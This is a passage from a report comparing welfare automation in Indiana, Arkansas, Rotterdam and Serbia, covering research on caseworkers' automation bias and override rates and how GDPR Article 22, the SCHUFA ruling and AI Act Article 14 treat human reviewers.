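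The Medicaid estimate is the weakest of the three. As a check, Wu and Meyer ran the same calculation on benefits that IBM's system did not handle. They found no effect on Social Security or Medicare, but enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment for poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by almost 3 percent. They suggest that people no longer had a caseworker to tell them about it. If so, caseworkers had been helping in a way that error rates don't measure. But enrolment in the two groups of counties may also have been diverging for an unrelated reason, which could account for a Medicaid effect of about the same size. The Medicaid result is also no longer statistically significant once the calculation allows for the state's conversion of counties in regional groups. The effects on food stamps and cash aid are too large to dismiss in this way.

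### Who lost benefits

People who left food stamps in the converted counties were worse off than those who left elsewhere. Their incomes over the three years to 2007 were 8 percent lower, they were 5 percent more likely to have a disabled person in the household, and they had received food stamps for longer. But new recipients in the converted counties were also poorer than new recipients elsewhere, which means the system kept out better-off applicants.

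In Wu and Meyer's explanation, paperwork deters both people who could manage it but do not need the benefit enough to bother and people who need the benefit badly but cannot manage the paperwork. The first group mostly give up when they apply. The second group are more often already on the programme, so they drop out at renewal. Food stamp enrolment fell by about 8 percentage points more in counties with high poverty rates than in other counties.

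One aim of the IBM system was to stop paying people who did not qualify, so keeping out better-off applicants could count in its favor, but official figures make it doubtful that the system achieved this aim. Wu and Meyer infer that some of those kept out were probably ineligible, because the share of Indiana's food stamp cases with an overpayment fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. Measured by money instead of cases, however, Indiana overpaid 5.5 percent in fiscal 2007 and the same share in 2009, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. The rate fell to 2.1 percent only in 2010, when the state was already replacing the system.

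### Lost judgement or lost help

The study cannot show that losing caseworkers caused the fall in enrolment, because the converted counties changed several things at once. Recipients lost their assigned caseworkers, but they also faced overloaded call centres and strict document rules, and they had to resend papers the county office already held because the new system accepted only scanned copies. Wu and Meyer cite Eubanks's figures of about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost by early 2009. It would have helped to separate the causes if any county had kept its caseworkers while sending documents to Marion, or had a call centre with enough staff, but none did.

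Enrolment in cash aid fell most and enrolment in Medicaid least, possibly because families on cash aid were in more difficulty to begin with. To test this, Wu and Meyer followed people who had been receiving cash aid, food stamps and Medicaid before the change. Among them, enrolment fell by 10 percent in cash aid and 4.5 percent in food stamps, but barely moved in Medicaid. They had all lost their caseworkers and faced the same call centres. The programmes differed mainly in how often they made people prove their eligibility again, although Medicaid recipients could also get help from hospitals and clinics that wanted them insured.

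This makes it unlikely that Indiana's main loss was caseworkers' judgement about who deserved help. Caseworkers were probably most valuable for routine help, such as telling a client which payslip was missing, noticing a wrong date, or finding a birth certificate that was already in the file. Software or a well-staffed telephone line might provide some of that, but only somebody who knew the case would realise that a client had not understood the letter.

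People can also lose benefits in the same way when caseworkers handle their cases. Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, studied food stamp recipients whose renewal interviews fell on later dates. Most of those who lost benefits because of a later interview soon returned, but a quarter stayed off the programme for more than a year. They were as needy as the average recipient, and no official had judged them ineligible.

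### The missing comparison in Arkansas

Arkansas should be a better place to test discretion, because its nurses used to set the hours of care themselves. Nobody appears to have checked whether they were consistent by sending two nurses separately to the same clients and comparing the hours each allowed. Neither side in the litigation produced good evidence that nurses had given similar people different hours.

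In June 2018 Judge Griffen ordered the state to publish figures on the nurses' work. The Arkansas Department of Human Services posted monthly numbers of assessments for 2005 to 2015, and of people it had failed to assess or reassess after February 2017. These figures are relevant to whether nurses had once coped with the workload that the state was now reluctant to give back to them. They don't include hours of care, so they can't show whether two people with the same needs got the same care.

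The best available evidence is how the formula changed existing clients' hours. Nearly as many people gained hours as lost them, and only about one in ten kept the same number. Hardly anyone would have gained hours if the formula had merely cut everyone's care to save money, so its results evidently differed from the nurses' judgments about who needed more help.

The state's figures on gains and losses do not settle whether the nurses or the formula was right. A nurse might have given one woman 40 hours of care a week and another 30, where the formula gives both 35. If the two women need the same care, the formula has corrected an inconsistency. If the first woman needs more, it has removed a justified difference. The figures would show one gain and one loss in either case.

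The nurses may not account for all of the disagreement. Some people's hours changed because of the vendor's choices and mistakes in the software. The department also said that, of the two older programmes, only the one for younger disabled adults had provided attendant care, while the one for elderly people had offered "some similar services". Elderly clients' hours before and after January 2016 are therefore hard to compare, because both the service and the way of allocating it were new.

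### Political pressure in Serbian centres

Main worried about caseworkers who stole for themselves, but social workers in Serbia have described pressure from above to give public money to other people. Stefanović and Vuković (2023) examined this pressure in *Network of Political Pressures in Social Welfare Centers*, a study for the Serbian civil society organisation CRTA. Between May and August 2023, they interviewed 25 people who worked in social welfare centres and two outside experts. The 27 interviewees came from 21 municipalities and had about 20 years' experience on average.

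Several social workers described payments that the rules did not allow. One said that the municipality's president ordered one-off aid for people who plainly failed the criteria. A claimant had openly told this social worker that a political party had sent him. Another described people arriving from the municipality with a note that they were to receive money. In return, the parties expected votes and attendance at rallies, and some recipients had to share their aid with the party.

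Some staff who refused faced no consequences, while others lost their positions or their jobs. One woman would not give a list of welfare recipients to a charity that a political party had founded. When she told the municipality's president about the request, he said he had sent the charity's representative himself. The centre's director later handed over the data.

If a social worker signs off on a payment because the mayor ordered it, and she expects to lose her job if she objects, her review is nominal even without software. Giving her more discretion would not help, because in practice the mayor would control how she used it. A fixed rule could protect her by giving her a reason to refuse other than her own opinion.

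Stefanović and Vuković acknowledge that their method gives only a limited view. They found many of their interviewees through other interviewees, so people with similar experiences may be over-represented. Most of their examples also concern aid that municipalities fund. Serbia's centres answer to both the national ministry and the municipality, and the staff paid by the municipality were under the most pressure. National law governs the monthly cash assistance that the Social Card registry checks, and state-paid staff handle it. The interviews therefore show how patronage worked in the centres, but not that it often decided who received that assistance.

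The interviews also do not show that the registry solved the problem. They took place more than a year after the Social Card Law came into force, and long-serving staff said that political interference had become bolder. Comparing records may make it harder to hide a payment to a party supporter who has a good salary, but it does little to stop a director who wants the payment made, particularly if the money comes from a municipal fund with its own rules.

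The same interviews contain examples of staff bending procedures for good reasons. One night the police brought a social worker an elderly man with dementia who had taken a bus and got lost. The local shelter would not admit him without a Covid test, and no clinic did tests at night. The social worker had no official car, so he took the man by taxi back to the city where the man's daughter was. Other staff paid for clients' transport themselves or used personal contacts to get them into hospital. Stefanović and Vuković think that even helpful improvisation does some harm, because it lets a badly run institution carry on unchanged and gets people used to working through favours. Their criticism of the institution is fair, but the man still needed help that night.

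### When judgement corrected errors

Rotterdam's results suggest that officials' judgement was more reliable when it rested on a specific observation than on a general impression of someone's character. Reports from colleagues and other agencies uncovered violations far more often than random checks did. An official who reports someone has usually noticed something definite, such as a partner who seems to live at the address. Caseworkers' notes on clients' assertiveness and appearance were much poorer evidence. The results do not show how many violations officials overlooked, or whether they were quicker to report some groups than others.

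A Serbian social worker who disregarded a scrapped car, or visited the house with the missing roof, knew a fact that the database lacked and that a colleague could have checked. Nobody could check in the same way whether an Arkansas client needed 40 hours of care or 45, and each nurse could develop her own habits without anyone noticing. This was a better reason to compare nurses' decisions regularly than to stop nurses from making them, since the state did not know how much their decisions differed.

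*Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, a study of unemployment insurance in the United States, found that automation improved accuracy in simpler programmes but could increase errors in more complex ones. Serbia's registry fits this finding. Software can easily identify recipients who have died, but it is harder to decide whether a family owns anything of value when its only car cannot be driven or sold. The registry could show only who owned the car.

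## What studies find about officials who receive algorithmic advice

A caseworker who knows that a family scrapped its car years ago can protect the family only if she is willing to contradict the software. The four cases provide little evidence of how willing caseworkers are to do this. Arkansas nurses could not change the formula's result, Rotterdam's consultants apparently never saw the score, and Serbian social workers disagreed about whether they could reject an alert. Better evidence comes from research on people who received algorithmic advice and were free to ignore it. Some of these studies are experiments, in which researchers control the advice but little depends on the decision. The rest come from working offices, where the decisions are real but it is usually hard to tell which outputs were wrong.

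### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias leads officials to accept a system's advice regardless of whom the case concerns. Selective adherence is the narrower tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits one's stereotypes. Suppose software wrongly flags two claimants, and the official distrusts the group that one of them belongs to. Automation bias would lead her to accept both flags. With selective adherence, she would accept the flag on the claimant from the distrusted group and correct the other. Her supervisor would then see someone who regularly overrides the system, while the uncorrected errors would fall mostly on one group.

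Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both tendencies in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Automation bias would have led participants to follow the algorithm more often than the expert, but they followed it no more often.

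This result is evidence against a special trust in machines, but not against deference in general. Someone who defers to any official-looking prediction would follow the algorithm and the expert equally often, so this design would detect no automation bias. In a welfare office, general deference is usually the problem, since a claimant gains nothing if her caseworker would have deferred to a human expert too.

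The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, and the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways. The civil servants were also judging an imaginary teacher, with no other cases waiting.

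Judges in Kentucky showed something like selective adherence in real decisions. They received risk scores for defendants awaiting trial but could override them. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, summarise a study by Alex Albright, who found that the gap between black and white defendants' incarceration rates grew after the scores were introduced. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was black. Some of those defendants may have differed in ways that the score did not capture, but black defendants evidently benefited less from a low or moderate score.

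### Advice from a discriminatory system

Agencies often present human oversight as protection against biased software. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research body, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They were not public officials, but they were used to choosing between applicants, and 55 percent often used decision-support software at work. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe the design:

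1. The researchers recruited 528 people as applicants. Each did sums against the clock and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would pay back.
2. They trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" ones used both, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.
3. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.
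4. One group decided alone, one with a fair model's grades and one with a generic model's grades. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals relied little on the models. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the advice every time. They were also just as likely to follow a generic model as a fair one, despite the warning.

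This modest influence was still enough to reverse a bias. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair model they favoured neither sex, and with the generic one they favoured men. Women were worse off than if the staff had had no software, but a manager who saw staff reject the advice nearly half the time would probably conclude that human oversight was working well.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. They also conclude that people followed the generic model more often when it favoured the same kinds of applicant as they did. Their results don't quite establish selective adherence, because the professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally with and without a model. Someone who prefers men will agree more often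 with a model that favours men because both pick the same applicant, even if she gives its advice no extra weight. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite research by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, who found that frontline officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. Agreement of that kind can have the same explanation. The distinction matters because teaching people to handle advice better will do little about a prejudice they would act on anyway.

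The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the experiment for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion for advice given as grades and for decisions worth a few euros. A language model can give reasons for its recommendation, which might make people more likely to follow it or give them more to disagree with. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards raised several concerns that would be familiar in a welfare office. They put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, wanted clearer guidance on when to override the advice, and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well.

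### Profiling in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The third profile, for people supposedly furthest from finding work, contained about a third of the unemployed and gave them access to almost no help. The software calculated each person's profile from the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview.

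The counsellor could then accept the profile without explanation, but to change it she had to type a justification into the system. The system recorded every change and displayed a highlighted warning that it did so. The labour ministry could inspect the changes.

*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by the sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites a 2015 ministry report in which counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles, or about one in 170. Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed at least one, so the option worked and many staff knew how to use it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, gives a rate of just under one in 100, probably from the same early statistics. A later figure is below 4 percent, so counsellors may have become somewhat more willing to change profiles.

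Automation bias does not explain such a low override rate well, because many staff had a poor opinion of the software. In a government evaluation reported by AlgorithmWatch, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, attribute the reluctance to override partly to policy and to how the offices were run.

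In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 more than two-thirds took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each question. Staff did not have to defend a profile that the software had chosen, but writing even a short justification for changing one would have made such a short interview noticeably longer. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

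Counsellors could also influence the result without changing it openly. They decided how to phrase each question, and sometimes skipped one because they thought they knew the answer. They had to fit each reply into a fixed list. The list of obstacles to finding work had 22 options, but homelessness was not one of them. One counsellor said she ticked "too much competition" if she thought a homeless person's only problem was the lack of an address, and poor job-search and self-presentation skills if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score.

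The 0.58 percent therefore understates how much counsellors affected the profiles. This hidden influence did not necessarily help unemployed people, who could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and could not appeal. Some did not even know they had been profiled. A written override, though inconvenient, left a reason that somebody could examine later.

It is also unclear how many profiles counsellors should have changed. The ministry had adjusted the scoring so that about 60 percent of people would fall into the second profile and 20 percent into each of the others, and it later changed these proportions. It had not tested whether the profiles matched what people needed. Nobody counted the unsuitable profiles, but Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, which suggests there were many.

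### What an override rate leaves out

An override rate combines two different things, how often reviewers reject wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones:

*override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × override rate on wrong outputs) + (share that are correct × override rate on correct outputs)*

Three imaginary offices each receive 1,000 outputs and override six, which is close to the Polish rate.

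| Office | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.6% | 0 |
| B | 200 | 6 | 0 | 0.6% | 194 |
| C | 200 | 1 | 5 | 0.6% | 204 |

Office A's reviewers are perfect, while office C's do slightly more harm than good because they leave 199 mistakes uncorrected and add five of their own. An auditor who had only the override rate could not tell the two offices apart.

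Office B's results are the hardest to interpret. Its reviewers never overrode a correct output, so they seem to recognise mistakes when they look for them, but they corrected only 3 percent. They may be rubber-stamping most outputs without reading them. Or they may notice many more mistakes but leave them alone because each override means extra work or trouble with a supervisor. Where overriding is forbidden, as it was for Arkansas nurses, the override rate is zero however many mistakes staff notice.

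An agency could find out which explanation is right by changing how much work an override takes. If Poland's ministry had dropped the written justification in half of its job centres, and the share of profiles changed there had risen from 0.6 to 5 percent, the requirement would have been deterring counsellors from making changes. If the rate had stayed the same, the ministry could have looked at workload, supervision or the counsellors' own judgement. The ministry would still have needed an independent check on a sample of profiles to know whether the extra changes were improvements.

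### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers compare how officials treated correct and incorrect risk scores. Call workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or higher, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

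For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for parts of some families' records, so workers saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made, using 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, since workers had no choice about them.

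The tool influenced the workers. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after they began using it, but their choices matched the scores more closely afterward. Among cases that qualified for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

They did not follow it blindly, however. Workers investigated 66 percent of the cases that carried the mandatory label on their screens, and so overrode 34 percent. When the label was a mistake, they investigated 57 percent and overrode 43 percent. The override rate on correct labels must have been below 34 percent, but its exact value depends on how many labels were wrong. If a fifth were, it would be about 32 percent, since

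*0.2 × 43 + 0.8 × 32 ≈ 34*

Workers therefore overrode wrong labels more often than correct ones, but they still followed most of the wrong ones.

They were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30 percent of the rest. Outside the top range, they treated overestimated scores much like correct ones, so families whose scores were too high got less protection. This is understandable, since a missed case of abuse can be fatal and an unnecessary visit usually is not. But it is discouraging for welfare claimants, because the algorithmic errors that harm them typically cast unjustified suspicion on them. Judges in Maryland made the opposite mistake, which suggests that officials look hardest for the kind of error they most want to avoid.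 In a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, the judges received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors, and they tended to discount those that were too harsh but follow those that were too lenient for violent offences.

In this comparison, a "wrong" score is one that differed from what the tool would have calculated with the right data, and even the corrected score could be a poor guide to a child's safety. Some independent evidence supports the workers' judgement. Among investigated cases with scores between 11 and 15, social workers provided services in more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15 percent of the others. But providing services was another official's decision, and it does not show what happened to the child.

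Allegheny's 34 percent override rate is not directly comparable with Poland's 0.58 percent, because it covers only the highest-risk cases, and Allegheny's workers had to turn some cases away for lack of resources. It does show that officials can still override often when doing so takes an extra step. Workers got a supervisor's approval to override a third of the labelled cases, which was probably at least as much trouble as typing a justification. The county also expected them to weigh the score against other information, such as what the caller had said.

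De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information was a main reason for the workers' success. When the tool recorded a family's history as zero, workers could look up the real history in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Polish counsellors, by contrast, had only a few minutes' conversation to go on, and had entered most of the answers themselves.

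The fault in Allegheny was also one a worker could detect, because the facts fed into the tool were wrong. Checking the facts would not have exposed a coding error like the one in Arkansas.

The Allegheny results may not last as experienced staff leave. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well, since new staff have never had to interpret the records without a score. They suggest that new staff may need training in using other information so that they do not rely too much on the tool.

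## How the law treats a human reviewer

An agency has a legal reason to keep a caseworker in the process even if she never catches a mistake. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so an agency that can point to a human decision-maker may fall outside the restriction. If her review is nominal, the claimant loses the protection against automated decisions without getting real human judgement.

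### Article 22 and the token gesture

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has banned decisions made entirely by a computer if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The ban applies even if the person doesn't object. An agency may still fully automate a decision if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. Welfare offices can rarely rely on a contract, or on the consent of someone who needs the money. The safeguards must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their side and challenge the result.

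The ban in Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, this would let an agency avoid the ban by having an official sign each decision. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in February 2018. They wrote that human involvement has to be meaningful, not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An official who routinely applies a computer-generated profile without influencing the result does not count. The guidelines do not bind courts, and this test does not mention time or penalties, though an official with four minutes per case can hardly consider all the relevant data.

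### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*. The case is better known as SCHUFA, after a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held about her. It disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

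The court set three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision, even though it was the bank that refused the loan. Otherwise, the court reasoned, claimants could be left without an explanation of the score, because the bank could not give one and the agency would not have to.

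SCHUFA makes it harder to hide an automated decision behind a later human one. But as a comment on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how closely banks followed the scores. The court did not say how often a reviewer may depart from the scores before they stop being decisive, or examine what bank staff did when they received a score.

Claimants would therefore need something like an override rate, though it cannot show why reviewers follow a system. Poland's job counsellors, who changed about one profile in 170, would probably have met the court's test. Rotterdam's income consultants would not have met it if they cleared about two-thirds of the people the model picked.

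### What remains arguable about Rotterdam's list

Rotterdam's determinations were therefore probably outside Article 22, but its choice of whom to investigate is a harder case. Dutch law lets public bodies fully automate decisions that leave little room for judgement, such as awarding child benefit, but not decisions based on profiling, which means using personal data to analyse or predict something about a person. Rotterdam's risk score was clearly profiling. The Leiden legal scholar Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, writes that no Dutch sector has a specific law lifting Article 22's ban for risk profiling. If picking someone from the list was a decision under Article 22, it was probably unlawful.

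The most detailed guidance is *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch data protection authority's (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) advice to the finance ministry on selecting tax returns for checks. The authority regards a system's choice as a decision if the choice has consequences for an individual, so Rotterdam's selections would qualify. No official seems to have assessed the selections before the invitations went out. The main dispute is whether an invitation significantly affected people.

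Much of the advice favours the city on this point. Under it, the extra time and effort of an ordinary check is not normally significant, and neither is a higher chance that an error comes to light. Describing a re-examination as a periodic conversation therefore helped the city, but its earlier statement that re-examinations had a considerable impact conflicts with that description.

The authority's examples of significant effects include an unannounced home visit that follows automatically from the selection, and a selection method that gives particular groups a structurally and substantially higher chance of investigation. The second example is probably the best argument against Rotterdam, because Lighthouse Reports found that people whose records showed poor Dutch were more than twice as likely to have a high score. Discrimination without an objective justification is also unlawful, however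 carefully a human reviews the result.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that the official handling a selected case must know how the selection works, so that she can judge whether it was justified. Rotterdam's consultants did not know how the city had selected the people they were reviewing. This protected recipients from automation bias, but it would count against the city under this requirement. The requirement makes sense for an official who decides whether to act on a score, but less so for one who examines everybody in the same way, since knowing the score might prejudice her.

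Other lawyers take a stricter view than the authority. In March 2024 the Dutch state's own attorney advised that selecting someone for an extra check was probably an automated decision with a significant effect. Çapkurt calls the authority's view questionable, partly because it overlooks further requirements in European human rights law. In a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the government accepted that, after SCHUFA, preparatory steps can count as automated decisions too. But in SCHUFA one organisation calculated the score and another used it, and the gap in legal protection that worried the court is smaller when one city does both. The government also acknowledged, in answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), that the norms for automated risk selection were still unsettled.

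Little is known about how other Dutch agencies use such tools. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, found that many public bodies make Rotterdam's argument that selection does not affect how an official judges the case. But only 36 of the 86 bodies they approached completed the questionnaire, and the researchers did not check what happened in practice. Some of the bodies interviewed were still working out which tools they used.

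### The argument under Serbian law

Serbia is outside the EU, but Article 38 of its 2018 Law on Personal Data Protection follows Article 22 closely. The labour ministry says the Social Card registry only collects records and sends alerts, and a social worker makes every decision. If so, the registry makes no automated decisions that Article 38 could restrict.

The claimants' supporters argue that the registry decides in practice. Amnesty International's *Serbia's Social Card Law* (2023), a submission to the Council of Europe's anti-racism commission, concedes that the system does not itself remove anyone from assistance. But the submission argues that social workers lack the time to check alerts properly and tend to suspend the benefit, as the system suggests. The evidence for this is thin, consisting only of conversations with social workers in Belgrade on a single day. The submission also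 relies on the GDPR, which does not bind the ministry, though Serbia is expected to follow it as a candidate for EU membership.

The Social Card Law itself may help the claimants more. It makes the registry's data authoritative, so a social worker who follows the law can hardly avoid relying heavily on the registry. Serbian courts could adopt the reasoning in SCHUFA, but they would need to know how often an alert leads to a termination, which the ministry has not published.

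The ministry could also argue that the Social Card Law authorises automated decisions. Article 38 allows automated decisions authorised by law if the law provides suitable safeguards, and comparing a person's income with a legal limit is the kind of task that Dutch law lets agencies automate. On the Dutch authority's reading, this comparison is also not profiling, because it applies a fixed rule to a recorded fact without predicting anything. But the ministry would have to give up its claim that the registry does not make decisions, and then defend the safeguards. According to Amnesty International, termination letters referred only to "data from electronic data base" and offered claimants no chance to clarify or correct the information.

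The claimants do not rely on this argument alone. *Legal challenge* (Ćurčic, Feruglio and Richmond-Bishop, 2022) describes a legal opinion with further objections to the amount of data the registry processes and to the registry's disproportionate effect on Roma. The judges in the pending constitutional case could therefore rule against the law without deciding whether the registry or the social worker makes the determination.

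### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 becomes relevant only when human involvement is missing or too weak. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
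- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the agency must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act include those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Rotterdam's model would probably qualify, because it estimated whether something was wrong with a person's benefit. The act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a decision, but not if they profile people. The other three systems probably would not count as AI, since the act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. An EU government could therefore use a formula like Arkansas's, and give nurses no say over the hours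 of care, without breaching Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not help much. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory model as readily as a fair one despite a warning. The power to disregard an output is more useful, and a similar rule in Serbia would have settled whether social workers may reject an alert. But the act sets no minimum time for a case and does not expressly protect staff from their superiors if they override a system. An agency could give its caseworkers an override button but only four minutes per claimant, and still argue that it had complied.

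These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending EU regulation published on 24 July postponed them for benefit systems to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Under the final text from the Council of the European Union, systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

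A city that introduces a risk model in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies. It is unclear whether retraining the model every year, as Rotterdam did, would count as a significant change. Agencies already have a weaker duty to support their staff's understanding of AI. The amended version of this duty does not require any particular level of knowledge, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

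### Notice and rule-making in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. The successful claims in Indiana and Arkansas depended largely on whether the state had explained a decision to the claimant or announced a new rule to the public. The courts did not rule on whether a state employee in Indiana had read the file before approving a closure, or whether a nurse in Arkansas should have been able to change the hours. Indiana's public-employee rule covered who employed the reviewer and did not address the quality of the review.

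The table shows how each approach would probably apply to systems like the four in this comparison, wherever they were used.

| System | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 | US rules on notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | Probably not, because contractor staff prepared the cases | No | The notice must identify what was missing |
| Arkansas | Probably yes, because the formula set the hours | Probably not | The state must explain the cut and announce the rule |
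| Rotterdam | Arguable for the selection | Probably yes | Little to enforce until the city cuts a benefit |
| Serbia | Depends on how far alerts decide the outcome | Probably not | The notice would have to identify the disputed record |

Under the American approach, claimants don't have to argue about whether a human or a computer made the decision. A woman whose payslip is missing from her file needs to know which payslip it is, whether a person or a computer made the error. Article 22 of the GDPR would not have helped most people in Indiana, where the problems often began with lost papers.

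In Arkansas, Article 22 would have addressed the lack of human control more directly. The ban would probably have covered the formula despite the nurse's involvement. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a human has to intervene between the automated decision and its consequences, and the nurse did her part before the formula produced the hours. The state would then have needed a law with suitable safeguards, including a way for clients to have a human intervene.

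American notice rules can expose an error if the agency has to give specific reasons and the claimant understands them well enough to appeal. The rules give much less protection to someone who misses the appeal deadline, or whose assessment answers are correct but whose care hours are wrong because of the software's code. An agency can also follow the rules without changing how it makes decisions. Arkansas brought its formula back with proper public notice in October 2018, but nurses still could not change the hours.
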